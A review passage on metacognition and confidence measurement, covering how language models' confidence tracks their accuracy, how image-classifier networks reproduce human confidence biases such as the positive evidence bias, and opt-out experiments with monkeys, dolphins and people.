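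When DeepSeek and Mistral gave their sentiment answers the lowest confidence rating, 1, those answers were wrong more than half the time, so reversing them would have improved accuracy. DeepSeek gave this rating to only 0.8% of its answers and Mistral to 1.9%. In a separate experiment, the models shifted their answers when the prompt described one kind of error as having serious consequences.

### Open questions and two corrections

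In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tested four models on open-ended questions: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one not (the "base" model). The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of tokens is), for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than by asking the models for ratings.

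The first version of the study reported M-ratios, which Cacioli later withdrew because open questions do not involve a two-way choice. The second version instead used metacognitive information, the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the model's confidence removes, and this reversed the comparison between models. On both question sets, the order of the four models by metacognitive information was the reverse of their order by accuracy. On TriviaQA, Mistral had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) but the most informative confidence (0.328), while Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy (60.0%) and the least informative confidence (0.143).

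Less accurate models appeared to monitor themselves better. Cacioli was cautious about this reading, partly because there were only four models. A more accurate model makes fewer obvious errors, and its remaining errors may be near misses that are hard to detect from confidence ratings. The pattern could therefore appear even if all four models monitored themselves equally well.

The third version corrected a simpler problem in the scoring program, which had accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or almost exactly. For a question about the author of *Middlemarch*, such a program would accept "George Eliot" but reject "The novel was written by George Eliot". Cacioli changed the program to accept answers that contained the right one. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its metacognitive information fell from 0.328 to 0.206. The other models' accuracy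 rose by only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The drop suggests that the wrongly rejected answers tended to have lower token probabilities than the accepted ones. Mistral's confidence partly reflected the style of the answer, and the scoring program had recorded this difference in style as a difference in correctness. After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. The TriviaQA result is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Cacioli no longer claims that less accurate models have more informative confidence.

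All type-2 measures compare confidence with a record of which answers were right, so errors in that record affect them all. Random scoring errors usually make a model's metacognition look worse. Errors that depend on the length or style of an answer can make it look better, as they did for Mistral. The corrected scores still contain errors. In a check of 630 further answers from seven models, 18.4% of those that the new program rejected were right, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The ranking of the models could therefore change again.

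Other papers can also repeat withdrawn results. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes several findings from the first version, among them the suggestion that training a model to follow instructions weakens its monitoring of scientific answers. In the corrected data, metacognitive information on science and technology questions was still lower for the instruction-trained Llama (0.140) than for the base model (0.256). But this is a single pair of models, and they also differ in accuracy.

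### What survived the corrections

Confidence was still more informative in some subject areas than in others. Science and technology was the weakest area for all four models. Gemma-2's metacognitive information ranged from 0.079 there to 0.275 in popular culture and entertainment. An earlier claim that arts and literature was the strongest area for every model did not hold once Cacioli included popular culture and sport. It is unclear whether the models monitor some subjects better, because one subject may have a wider mix of easy and hard questions than another.

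Temperature affected accuracy more than the quality of confidence. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, all four models became less accurate, but metacognitive information varied by no more than 0.027 for three of them. In the fourth, the base version of Llama, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. For most of these models, lowering the temperature would give more right answers but would not make the remaining errors easier to find.

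The most practical result became stronger after the correction. Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved:

| Model | All answers | Most confident half | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

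The four models now rank in the same order by metacognitive information as by gain. Some agreement is expected, because both figures come from the same answers and confidence values. The size of the gains matters more, because it shows that filtering by even a simple average of token probabilities can remove many errors if the user is willing to give up half the answers. The experimenter selected the answers afterwards, so the gains do not show that the models themselves would decline the right questions.

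### M-ratios from open questions

Another study by Cacioli (2026), *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, shows how unstable the M-ratio can be when questions are open-ended. It examined quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The instruction-trained Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions in a compressed format and in a 16-bit format, and Cacioli calculated an M-ratio for each of four subject areas.

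The ratio for arts and literature went from the lowest in the compressed format (0.61) to the highest in the 16-bit format (1.54), while the ratio for geography fell from 1.21 to 0.80. The subject rankings in the two formats were uncorrelated. Cacioli concluded that quantisation had changed how the model's metacognitive efficiency varied across subjects.

The AUROCs do not show a change that large. They went from 0.71 to 0.68 for arts and literature, and from 0.62 to 0.64 for science. The four areas kept the same order, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. Cacioli attributes the M-ratio's instability to d', which changed by different amounts in different areas. d' was also low throughout (0.37 to 0.89), and dividing by a small number makes the ratio unstable. Cacioli's later argument against using M-ratios for open questions applies here too. Because of these problems, the study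 is better evidence about the M-ratio than about the effects of quantisation.

The same problem affected an attempt to improve the model. Cacioli trained it on 651 examples meant to raise its confidence in correct science answers, because science had the lowest M-ratio in earlier results from the compressed model. But Cacioli evaluated the training in the 16-bit format, where science already had one of the higher M-ratios. After the training, the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong science answers had doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d' for science had fallen from 0.66 to 0.54. These estimates are imprecise. When Cacioli compared this training with training on all subjects, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d' ran from −0.46 to 0.42, so there could be a large effect in either direction.

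### How the rating scale affects the result

When researchers ask a model to rate its confidence as a number, the scale influences the rating. Dai and Wang tested this with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common misconceptions, and with school-level arithmetic problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of their six main models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers at 100, and about 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and about 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right.

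Models strongly prefer round numbers, even on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 values are multiples of five, but these made up between 58% and 68% of each model's ratings. For one model, 21% of the ratings fell well outside the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models' ratings stayed close to the top rather than spreading over the new range. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour numbers that are common in their training text. In two models whose token probabilities they could inspect, multiples of five accounted for more than 90% of the probability among the most likely tokens for the rating.

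Dai and Wang also report that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100. The M-ratio was higher on the shorter scale for all six models and for a seventh that they added for this comparison. The gain ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) to 0.08 for the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B (0.71 to 0.79). A scale from 0 to 5 gave lower ratios than either of the other two. For GPT-5.2, the gain stayed at 0.03 when they changed the temperature or the wording of the prompt.

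These ratios do not measure metacognitive efficiency, however. Dai and Wang calculate d' from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. They calculate meta-d' with the same formula, but set the cut-off at 90% or 95% of the scale. The ratio therefore compares confidence at two cut-offs, rather than comparing confidence with the evidence behind the answer.

A fixed cut-off also treats the scales differently. Only one rating is above 90% of the maximum on a 0–5 scale, compared with two on a 0–20 scale and ten on a 0–100 scale. Some of the apparent benefit could come from where the ratings the models use most often fall relative to the cut-off. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on the arithmetic problems was only 78%, which is surprisingly low for a recent model, so the scoring may have rejected some correct answers.

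The finding that ratings cluster on a few values is much more secure, because it requires only counting the ratings. A 0–20 scale is reasonable to try, but it still needs testing with a measure that does not depend on a fixed cut-off.

### Model size and reasoning

Steyvers and Peters report that larger models tend to have better calibration and sensitivity. In Dai and Wang's data, the larger of two Qwen3 models had an AUROC of 0.82 and the smaller one 0.74. But the larger model also answered more questions correctly (79% against 68%), and higher accuracy by itself tends to raise the AUROC. Liu and colleagues note that the evidence on size comes mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and from commercial models of undisclosed size, tested on different tasks.

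It is also unclear whether reasoning before answering improves confidence ratings. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to judge their own answers. The tasks all involved manipulating digits. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, GPT-5, which reasoned before answering, had the most stable M-ratios, but they did not compare it with the same model without reasoning.

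### Comparisons with people

A few studies have given people and language models the same task. Steyvers and Peters cite one by Cash and colleagues in which both groups tended to be overconfident and could reach similar metacognitive sensitivity. Liu and colleagues draw on this work and on a study by Pavlovic and colleagues. They report that commercial models sometimes separated their right answers from their errors better than people did, for example when predicting the results of American football games. However, Pavlovic and colleagues found models that were underconfident on a coaching task.

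The samples are often too small to compare models with humans precisely. Liu and colleagues note that these experiments tend to use fewer than 50 items. If a model gets 30 of 50 items right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.84, so a human average of either 0.60 or 0.80 would be consistent with no difference between the model and humans. Servajean and Servajean's experiments had thousands of trials, and their intervals for the AUROC extended only about 0.01 or 0.02 either side of the estimate.

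Cash and colleagues found that models struggled to adjust their confidence after a task based on how well they had done, a limitation they did not find in people. Measuring this adjustment tests whether a subject uses its own track record, which a rating given alongside each answer does not isolate.

### Where the information comes from

Ratings can show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its errors well enough to be useful. Servajean and Servajean argue that this separation is what matters for managing risk, whatever process produces the ratings. They do not claim that the models truly monitor themselves.

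Their missing-"the" task shows why the ratings cannot settle that question. "She closed door behind her" has an obvious gap, but "Dogs next door barked all night" sounds natural even though the original may have begun with "The dogs". A model will probably make more errors on sentences like the second, and it can lower its confidence just because they are ambiguous. A person who had never seen the model's answers could give similar ratings from the sentences alone and predict many of the same errors.

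## Networks trained on perceptual tasks and human confidence biases

Researchers have more control over pictures than over sentences. They can strengthen both the signal and the noise in a picture so that people's accuracy stays the same, then check whether their confidence changes. It often does, and psychologists disagree about why. Some have trained neural networks on the same tasks as models of human confidence. These networks are image classifiers, much smaller than language models, but they show in detail how confidence can come to depend on a visible feature of the question.

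### The positive evidence bias

Suppose a picture shows a 4 and a 6 superimposed, and the task is to say which digit has the higher contrast. If the 4 does, its contrast is evidence for the right answer and the contrast of the 6 is evidence against it. When an experimenter raises both contrasts in a way that keeps the task equally hard, people report more confidence but are no more accurate. They base their confidence on the evidence for the option they chose and largely neglect the evidence against it, which is called the positive evidence bias. A similar effect appears when the experimenter raises the contrast of a single pattern together with its visual noise.

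*Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* (2016) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 15 people judged the orientation of patterns. When the positive evidence was high, they were more confident (p = 0.008) and responded slightly faster (877 milliseconds against 908), but their d' did not differ reliably. An experiment with so few people could easily miss a real difference in d', but a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about nine to one.

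Suppose there are 5 units of evidence that a digit is a 4 and 3 units that it is a 6, and these then rise to 9 and 7. The difference is 2 both times, so confidence based on the difference would stay the same, while confidence based only on the evidence for the chosen digit would rise. Many psychologists concluded that people use the difference to choose, but then rate their confidence using only the evidence for their choice. That seems wasteful, because the evidence against the choice was available a moment earlier.

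Maniscalco and colleagues found further support for the one-sided rule in 2016. People had to tell two patterns apart, and the experimenters varied the contrast of only the second one. As it became clearer, d' rose, but meta-d' fell on trials where people answered "first", meaning that their confidence distinguished right answers from errors less well. The one-sided rule predicts this because a person who mistakes a very clear second pattern for the first must have received unusually strong evidence for the first, and so will be confident in the error.

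### A network that estimates its own accuracy

*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the bias would appear in a system trained only to judge its own accuracy. The network turns an image into a list of numbers that feeds two output layers. One classifies the image, and the other gives the probability that the classification is correct. The training used no human confidence ratings, and the target for the confidence layer was 1 when the classification was right and 0 when it was wrong.

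Webb and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits, and a deeper version on small colour photographs of objects such as cats and cars. They varied contrast and noise during training, then tested 100 trained copies on new images at contrast and noise levels that gave equal accuracy. On both image sets, confidence was higher when contrast and noise were both high. The bias also appeared with superimposed images. In a third version, the network learned from rewards to classify a pattern as tilted left or right, and could decline for a smaller, guaranteed reward. It declined less often when contrast and noise were both high. The digit networks also reproduced the drop in meta-d' that Maniscalco and colleagues had found.

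The bias depended on the training images:

| What varied in the training images | Effect of high contrast and high noise on confidence |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | 0.05 higher |
| Contrast only | 0.27 higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Both, with a fixed ratio between them | No difference |

When only contrast varied, contrast was an excellent predictor of whether the network would be right, and the network learned to rely on it. When only noise varied, the network learned to lower its confidence for noisy images. When the ratio of contrast to noise was fixed, neither feature was informative. In general, meta-d' was highest for networks whose training images varied in the same way as the test images.

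### Whether the bias is rational

Webb and colleagues argue that the bias is a good strategy applied outside the conditions it suits. To find out what an ideal observer would do, they used a separate network to compress each training image into two numbers. The images of each digit formed an elongated cloud of points, with 2.44 times as much variance along one axis as along the other. If the clouds had been round, the balance of evidence would have been the best guide to confidence. The clouds for two digits pointed in directions about 51 degrees apart, compared with only about 11 degrees when all training images had the same contrast.

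The ideal observer for these clouds showed the same biases as the network. Webb and colleagues then varied the contrasts of two superimposed digits independently and compared how well different rules predicted the network's confidence. The ideal observer explained 89% of the variation, the one-sided rule 82% and the balance rule 42%. No rule could have explained much more than 90%, because the trained copies differed from each other. The one-sided rule was therefore a good approximation, which may be why it fitted human data well.

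Choice and confidence also came from the same internal signal. In the two-choice network, one direction in the activations predicted the choice. A second direction predicted confidence, and its value was close to the absolute value of the first. Confidence was therefore roughly the distance from the boundary between the two answers, as in signal detection theory. This means a confidence bias can arise without a separate, poorer source of evidence.

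The claim about natural images goes further than the experiments do. The images were real digits and photographs, but the experimenters chose the range of contrasts and sampled it evenly. The experiments showed that the bias makes sense for an observer who has learned from images of varying contrast, but not that people acquired it this way. The drop in meta-d' largely disappeared when Maniscalco and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence ratings, which supports the claim. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* reports evidence against it. Two of its four models of a rational observer reproduced the bias in choices between two stimuli, but none could explain why people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when one of the stimuli was unusually dark.

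A similar bias can arise without any variation in contrast if there are more than two options. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) derives this for an observer whose confidence is the probability of the chosen option. Let p(a) be that probability and p(i) the probability of one rival. Then:

effect of evidence for a ÷ effect of evidence for i = (1 − p(a)) / p(i)

With two options, p(i) equals 1 − p(a), so the ratio is 1 and both kinds of evidence count equally. With ten options, if the chosen one has a probability of 0.55 and the others 0.05 each, the ratio is 9. Evidence for the chosen option then affects confidence nine times as much as evidence for any single rival. But if the evidence for all nine rivals rises by the same amount as the evidence for the chosen option, confidence stays the same. This effect cannot fully explain the bias, because the bias also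 appears when people and networks choose between only two options.

### Networks without a separate confidence output

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the bias in ordinary classifiers. They used convolutional networks, which process images by applying small filters across them. Each network output a single number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 meant "counterclockwise", a number above 0.5 meant "clockwise", and the distance from 0.5 determined the confidence. This number already combines the evidence for and against, so the network cannot ignore one side when computing confidence.

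Shekhar and Rahnev trained 25 copies of each of three networks, from a simple four-layer one to the 50-layer ResNet-50, on three orientation tasks. They increased what they call stimulus energy by raising contrast together with something that made the task harder, such as noise. In one task, a four-layer network had to find the higher-contrast grating of two superimposed ones. The contrasts were 0.2 and 0.168 at the lowest energy, and 0.6 and 0.575 at the highest. Accuracy stayed at about 70%, but confidence rose with energy in every network and every task.

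Higher energy moved the evidence distributions for the two answers further apart and also widened them. For example, if the means start at −0.5 and +0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the means and standard deviation then double, d' stays at 1 and accuracy stays at 69%. But if high confidence requires evidence below −2 or above +2, the share of highly confident answers rises from 7% to 38%. Keeping the same cut-offs is enough to produce this rise, without any special rule for confidence.

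Each network reproduced the drop in meta-d' on only two of the three tasks. Shekhar and Rahnev also had the networks judge whether eight coloured patches were, on average, more red or more blue. Stronger colours and greater variation between patches make people less confident at equal accuracy, but they made the networks more confident. People may give less weight to extreme patches, and these networks had no built-in mechanism for doing so.

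### RTNet and the time it takes to decide

An ordinary convolutional network gives the same answer every time it processes an image, and it does the same amount of work on easy and hard images. People's answers and effort both vary. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, built a network that also varies in these ways. RTNet processes an image repeatedly, drawing new connection weights at random from learned distributions for each pass. It adds up the evidence for each option separately until one total reaches a threshold. That option is its answer, and the number of passes is its response time.

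Rafiei and colleagues compared 60 copies of RTNet with 60 people. The people saw images of the digits 1 to 8, with varying amounts of noise, for 300 milliseconds each. They named the digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, under instructions that emphasised either speed or accuracy. RTNet reproduced six known features of human decisions. It varied its answers to the same image, traded accuracy for speed, took longer on hard images, and had a long tail of slow responses. It was also faster and more confident when it was right. However, it changed its answer to a repeated image only 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

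The researchers also tested how well RTNet and three other networks predicted each person's responses to individual images. CNet passes signals between layers with delays, BLNet has connections that feed activity back into the same layer, and MSDNet can produce a response from an early layer. The table shows each network's correlation with individual people as a share of the noise ceiling. The noise ceiling is how well the average of the other 59 people predicted the same person.

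| Network | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |

The confidence result is weaker evidence for RTNet than the table suggests. All four networks were more confident when they were right. Within any single combination of difficulty and instructions, RTNet predicted human confidence no better than BLNet or MSDNet. Much of its advantage therefore came from differences between conditions rather than between images. RTNet's accuracy is not purely a prediction either, because the researchers adjusted the image noise and the threshold until each network's average accuracy matched people's.

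### Different ways to read confidence from a classifier

A classifier with eight options produces eight activations, and there are many ways to turn them into one confidence value. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, applied seven read-outs to RTNet and compared them with the ratings from the 60 people. Some used the raw activations, which the softmax read-out converts directly into shares that add up to 1. Others used probabilities calculated from the pattern of activations each digit usually produces.

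The comparison used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better. Every read-out had the same three parameters, the cut-offs between the four confidence ratings, which the researchers fitted to each person.

| Read-out | Average AIC points behind the best |
|---|---|
| Highest activation minus second highest | 0 |
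| Probability of the chosen digit minus the average of the rest | 11.6 |
| Probability of the chosen digit minus that of the runner-up | 15.7 |
| Entropy of the eight probabilities (lower means more confident) | 22.4 |
| Activation for the chosen digit alone | 58.7 |
| Highest softmax value | 69.8 |
| Probability of the chosen digit alone | 80.6 |

The best-fitting read-out uses the activations for only two of the eight options, the chosen digit and one alternative, so it does include evidence against the choice. A read-out that used only the chosen digit's activation, the one-sided rule behind the positive evidence bias, fit much worse. Together with the two earlier sets of experiments, this result makes it doubtful that people literally ignore contrary evidence.

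Different read-outs of confidence can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose a network's probabilities for one image are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, while for another image the top option has 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. The top probability is the same for both. The gap between the top two options is larger for the second image (0.4 against 0.05), which implies more confidence in that answer. But the second image also has higher entropy (2.16 bits against 1.23), which implies less.

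The read-out that best fits human confidence may not be the best one for monitoring a network. Shekhar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that softmax and entropy could be more informative about the network's own performance because these read-outs use all the options. Their seven read-outs also did not include a trained confidence layer like the one Webb and colleagues used.

### What a match with human confidence shows

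Several quite different networks are more confident when they are right, and several show the positive evidence bias, so reproducing either pattern is weak evidence about how people compute confidence. But it can show that a proposed mechanism isn't needed to produce the pattern, as Shekhar and Rahnev did for the one-sided rule. A network's failure to match people, as in the colour task, is often more informative, though it may come from differences in how people and networks process images rather than in how they compute confidence.

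It also matters whether researchers predicted a pattern or fitted it. Neither Webb and colleagues nor Shekhar and Rahnev trained their networks to show the bias, so its appearance was a real result, although both groups chose test images that equalised accuracy. In the comparison of read-outs, the fitted cut-offs largely determined the model's average confidence for each person. When Shekhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with BLNet, MSDNet and CNet, the average confidence of model and person correlated very highly in every case (the median was 0.93), even though these networks fitted the full data at least 430 AIC points worse than RTNet, probably because they did not reproduce people's choices. The variation between digits was a stricter test, because the researchers did not fit a separate cut-off for each digit, and there too the difference between the top two activations came closest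 overall to human confidence.

### Comparing confidence at equal accuracy

The positive evidence bias is visible only because the experimenters kept accuracy constant. If clearer pictures had raised both accuracy and confidence, the extra confidence could have been justified. Similarly, a language model that is more confident about famous people than about obscure ones may simply be more accurate about the famous ones. To detect a bias, a researcher would need two sets of questions, one about famous people and one about obscure people, that the model answers equally accurately.

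A biased signal can still carry information about correctness. In the example of the two evidence distributions, the type-2 AUROC is 0.66 both before and after the doubling, and mixing the two conditions equally in one test lowers it only to about 0.65. Shekhar and Rahnev's networks were badly overconfident. Their average confidence was above 0.9 in most cases, while their accuracy was about 70%. But at every energy level, they were more confident in their right answers than in their errors. Rescaling their confidence to better match their accuracy removed much of the overconfidence but not the effect of energy.

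Webb and colleagues also produced the opposite case, in which the choices remained good but confidence became uninformative. They reduced the activations in the first layer of a trained network to 1% of their normal strength to imitate the brain damage behind blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to objects they say they cannot see. The damaged network still had a high d', but its meta-d' was about zero. Its confidence was also low, so a researcher who measured only average confidence could have mistaken this loss of information for caution.

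Even when a network's confidence separates right answers from errors, it may only reflect how hard each image is. In the networks' orientation tasks, images at the same energy level had the same contrast and variability, but random noise still made some harder than others, and a second network could detect that difference too. RTNet allows a stricter test because some of its errors come from its own random weights. If it classifies the same image correctly once and incorrectly once, the image can't explain a difference in confidence between the two answers. The same comparison would work for people, who also change their answers to repeated images, and for a language model that gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

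## Opt-out tasks with animals and people

Webb and colleagues let one of their networks turn down a trial in exchange for a smaller, guaranteed reward. Psychologists have given animals this choice since the 1990s. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a version in which the animal can take a test and earn a large reward if it is right, or avoid the test and receive a small, guaranteed reward.

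An animal that can monitor itself should decline the tests it would have failed. Suppose it would pass 70 of 100 tests if it had to take them all. If it declines 30 at random, it will still pass about 70% of the rest. But if it would have failed 20 of those 30, it will pass 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. To measure this difference, the experimenter mixes in forced trials, which the animal cannot decline, and compares its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the tests it chose to take.

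### The dolphin and monkey experiments

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues published the first report of metacognition in a nonhuman animal. They played tones to a bottlenosed dolphin, which had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. The closer a lower tone came to 2,100 hertz, the more often the dolphin pressed the wrong paddle. The researchers then added a third paddle that let the dolphin swap the trial for an easy one with a 1,200-hertz tone. The dolphin rarely pressed it after the lowest tones, but pressed it more often as the pitch approached 2,100 hertz.

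Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), points out that the difficult tones were all in one range of pitch. The dolphin might have learned to press the third paddle for tones in that range without feeling unsure, just as it had learned when to press the other two.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a memory task that avoids this problem. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick out the matching image in a test. At the end of the wait, before the test images appeared, it could accept the test and earn a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline it and get a guaranteed but less attractive food. On other trials it had to take the test. The images were new every day, so the monkeys could not learn which ones to avoid.

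The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on forced ones. They declined more often after long waits, and declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown no image to remember. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' memory faded over long waits, but they still performed well when they could decline the test.

*Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes a similar design by Tanaka and Funahashi, who studied how a monkey's brain activity relates to its confidence while it remembers a location. The monkey had to look towards the location after a wait, and the researchers made the test harder by showing more distractors during the wait. The monkey could see the distractors, so it could have learned to decline whenever there were many. To rule this out, researchers need to compare chosen and forced tests with the same number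 of distractors.

### Monitoring and the criterion for answering

How often a subject declines depends on the rewards as well as on its ability to monitor itself. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separated the two in people. In their model, a person finds the best available answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives the answer if that probability reaches a criterion. The rewards and penalties determine where the criterion should be. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, answering gains points on average when the probability is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the probability has to be above 10/11, or about 91%.

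Raising the criterion helps only if the estimates are informative. For example, suppose half of a person's best answers are right, and the person's estimates are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a criterion t:

share of given answers that are right = (1 + t) / 2

share of all questions answered correctly = (1 − t²) / 2

Both shares are 50% when t = 0. The first rises to 75% when t = 0.5 and 95% when t = 0.9, while the second falls to 37.5% and then 9.5%, so each further gain in accuracy requires withholding more right answers. If the estimates were unrelated to correctness, the first share would stay at 50% and the second would still fall as t rose. A person who always knew which answers were right could withhold only the wrong ones, raising the first share to 100% and keeping the second at 50%.

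Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. Some had to recall the answers and others chose from five options. In the first round, the students answered every question and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the second round, they could skip questions. Each right answer earned one shekel, and each wrong one cost either one shekel (the low penalty) or ten (the high penalty).

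| | Recall | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when students had to answer everything | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| Right answers among those given, low penalty | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Right answers among those given, high penalty | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly, low penalty | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly, high penalty | 38.5% | 43.6% |

The high penalty does not appear to have reduced the number of right answers the recall students gave, but the high-penalty groups had also done better in the first round. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the high penalty raised the share of given answers that were right from 81.4% to 88.7%, and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%. The change came from the students' criterion, meaning how confident they had to be to give an answer, and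 not from their monitoring, because they had made their probability estimates before they learned about the penalty.

Students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. In the recall test, the gamma correlation (a measure of agreement in rank order) was 0.97 between confidence and the decision to answer, but 0.87 between confidence and correctness. When they chose from five options, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.68. People can also avoid errors by giving a less precise answer instead of declining, such as "the 1860s" instead of "1867" (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014).

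The distinction between monitoring and criterion matters for animals too. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that capuchin monkeys rarely declined difficult trials in a visual task, even when errors brought penalties. When researchers changed the rewards, the capuchins declined more of the trials they were likely to fail. Capuchins tolerate risk well, so their reluctance to decline may come partly from a low criterion rather than poor monitoring.

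### How reward learning can produce the same results

An animal has to learn through rewards what the option to decline does. According to the associative objection, it may learn only which response brings the most reward for each stimulus. Errors bring no reward and may bring a delay or another penalty, while declining always brings some reward, so declining becomes the stronger response to stimuli that often lead to errors.

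A simple model shows that this is enough to produce the typical results. Suppose an animal has to classify tones as higher or lower than some boundary, and its hearing adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For each pitch it hears, the animal keeps a strength V for each response. After each trial, it adjusts the strength of the response it made:

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With enough practice, V settles close to the average reward for that response at that pitch. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an error 0 and declining 0.69, and the experimenter uses tones spread evenly over a wide range. For a tone that sounds 0.5 above the boundary, the average reward for answering "higher" is also about 0.69. Declining is therefore the strongest response whenever the pitch sounds less than 0.5 from the boundary on either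 side. The model then behaves as follows:

| Actual distance of the tone from the boundary | Share declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when the animal chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% | 99% |

The simulated animal declines difficult trials more often than easy ones and is more accurate when it has a choice, but it has learned only the average payoff of three responses. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti describe their own model, which also uses only familiar learning principles and meets both of these criteria in most of the tasks researchers have used.

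The results still have some value despite this objection. Each row of the table covers a single tone, so the higher accuracy on chosen than on forced trials comes from noise in the animal's own hearing. Someone who knew only which tone had been played could not have predicted which presentations the animal would decline. The increase in declining from one row to the next is weaker evidence, because anyone who knew the pitch could have predicted it. Pooling easy and hard trials mixes the two kinds of evidence and can inflate the benefit of choosing, just as it inflates the M-ratio. Declining every hard trial raises accuracy even if the animal cannot tell its right answers from its errors at either level of difficulty.

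Hampton calls information "public" if an observer could also use it. This includes surface cues, such as the pitch of a tone, and the animal's own behaviour. Animals often respond more slowly and waver between options when they are about to make an error, and they could learn to decline whenever this happens.

Response competition is another possible explanation. If an animal has the options to answer and to decline at the same time, it may answer at once when it knows the answer. When it doesn't know, it is slower to answer, so it has more time to decline. It would then decline more often when it didn't know the answer, even if it wasn't monitoring its own knowledge.

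The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond to uncertainty, but argues that they could do so by judging risk or feeling anxious, without representing their own state of mind. He has also proposed a mechanism that holds back action when two plans are almost equally strong. Subias and colleagues relate his argument to the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. Accuracy scores can't show whether an animal knows its own state. But if an animal's anxiety rises before its errors and not before its correct answers to equally difficult items, the anxiety carries information about correctness, whether or not the animal understands what the feeling means.

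### What the controls exclude

Forced trials show whether declining improves accuracy, but as the model demonstrates, they cannot rule out reward learning as an explanation. Offering the choice before showing the test rules out response competition and hesitation over the test itself. This timing can change the results greatly. Orangutans and gorillas tended to choose a guaranteed grape over searching for two grapes when they lacked the information they needed. But when the choice came before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment still avoided the test.

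Delaying feedback makes it harder to learn which response to a stimulus is rewarded. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman and colleagues (2010) gave people and monkeys a series of very different tasks, with feedback only after each block of trials. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that simple reinforcement learning can also explain this pattern. An animal that answers many difficult trials in a block will usually receive less reward at the end of it, so delayed feedback still contains some information. The delay therefore weakens the associative explanation but does not rule it out.

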